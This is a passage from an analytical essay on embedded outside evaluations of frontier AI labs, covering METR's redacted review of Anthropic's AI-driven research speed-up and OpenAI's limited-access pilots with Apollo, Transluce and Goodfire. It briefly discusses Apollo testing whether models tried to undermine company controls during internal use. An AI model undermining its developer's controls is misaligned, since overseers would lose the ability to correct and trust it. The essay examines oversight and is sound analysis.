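All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and an agreed way to score them. METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks tracks broader ability, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the limit to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

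METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

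In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

### What Anthropic redacted

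METR opens its assessment by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to keep the information from helping its competitors.

METR had the right to disclose redactions and used it to describe them in some detail. A table lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes in the text cover the other important redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

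The study's subject made heavy redaction likely. Evidence on how Anthropic is speeding up its research is also what a competitor would need to copy its methods, so a rule that protects commercial secrets removes the best evidence first. A study of whether models lie to their users would probably have less evidence redacted.

Readers can examine METR's public reasoning about benchmark growth, including the analyses that give low figures. They have much less information for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz says one of the report's central conclusions is that no bottleneck was observed, but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

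Mowshowitz also infers that METR's full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of it could have made a reader less certain. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, which would let lawmakers check METR's judgment without showing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

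### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to use this channel, particularly after the dismissals in October.

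OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce also expects broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

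These replies are a better defense of the pilots than of the pledge. A lack of common standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The program may well satisfy the Accord, which asked only for partnerships with outside auditors or evaluators.

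Apollo has since complained about how OpenAI applies the terms. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, says OpenAI has limited the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). Even before this dispute, Apollo considered the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation.

One of the four claims Apollo is trying to test is that models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this, so even Apollo's narrow access could produce an important finding. But finding no attempts in one part of one model's training would only weakly support the claim, because an attempt could have happened elsewhere. Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its work, which should stop OpenAI from presenting such a result as proof that no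 attempts occurred.

### Access and evidence

Another common objection is the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). For example, a press release could truthfully have described METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident as unprecedented access, but the investigators could not query the model and relied on unreliable AI agents to read much of the record.

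Good evidence also requires a sound method. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had non-public material but no embedded team. It found that Anthropic's staff survey used too small a sample and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. An embedded team that relied on the same survey would have had equally weak evidence, though it could more easily have run a new one.

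Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in how companies choose evaluators.

Evaluators respond mainly by publishing the limits of their work. Transluce, for example, will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures can't replace the missing evidence, but they let readers see which questions the evaluator couldn't examine.

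### Working closely with the developer

Daily contact can make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they assess. Gyges argues that METR was already too close to Anthropic before the October arrangement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job, and six people are a small team to cover a company's models, training and internal use of AI.

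The member of METR's November team who was discussing a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but embedding evaluators in a company will probably create more of these conflicts, because the evaluators spend months showing their skills to a possible employer.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it can't criticise Anthropic. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that the company's public wording could have been more informative. According to Mowshowitz, the November estimate also surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Evaluators who looked only for evidence to confirm their opinions would be less likely to get a result that surprised them. But the result fits Amodei's public argument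 that AI is speeding up its own development, so it is weak evidence that METR would publish a finding that seriously harmed Anthropic.

Gyges's criticism about authority is harder to answer. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. Still, the company could remove a question during the assessment, which a bank could not do to its examiners. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

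Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. According to a press report that he cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, its findings are better treated as help for OpenAI's safety team than as an outside check on it.

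### When nobody else can repeat the test

Embedded evaluations often can't be repeated, whereas an outside evaluator can usually rerun a public benchmark on a released model and compare the scores. A second organisation can't rerun METR's analysis at Anthropic without the internal models, data and interviews, and even METR may not be able to repeat it once Anthropic replaces those models. If another evaluator later reports that OpenAI is speeding up 1.5 times, readers won't know whether OpenAI is speeding up less than Anthropic or the second evaluator measured something else.

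Two teams could check each other's work. The developer would give both the same records, and each would write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. OpenAI has admitted four organisations, which partly meets the open letter's second condition, but they mostly have different assignments. Apollo and METR will both study misbehaviour in training, so their findings may overlap. But only Transluce is due to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so the other three might not catch its mistakes.

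Parallel teams also can't find what the developer withholds from both. Suppose each team misses 20% of serious problems. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 4%. But if half of each team's misses are problems in records that neither team can see, and the rest are independent, together they would miss about 11%. Giving the second team wider access would help more than adding a third team with the same restrictions.

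A common protocol makes results from different companies easier to compare, even if nobody can repeat them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR followed one process at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning traces. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Because the evaluator, period and questions were the same, a difference between two companies' results is less likely to come from the method. But a flaw in METR's method would have affected all four results.

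Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the scope, the supporting evidence and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The evaluator would also have to keep some questions and measures the same so that readers could compare reports over time. Embedded evaluators could also run part of each assessment on a released model and publish the tasks and settings. Another organisation could then repeat that part and check whether the method works, even though it couldn't test the internal models. Transluce's restriction pushes it towards this approach, since it will publish results only about released models.
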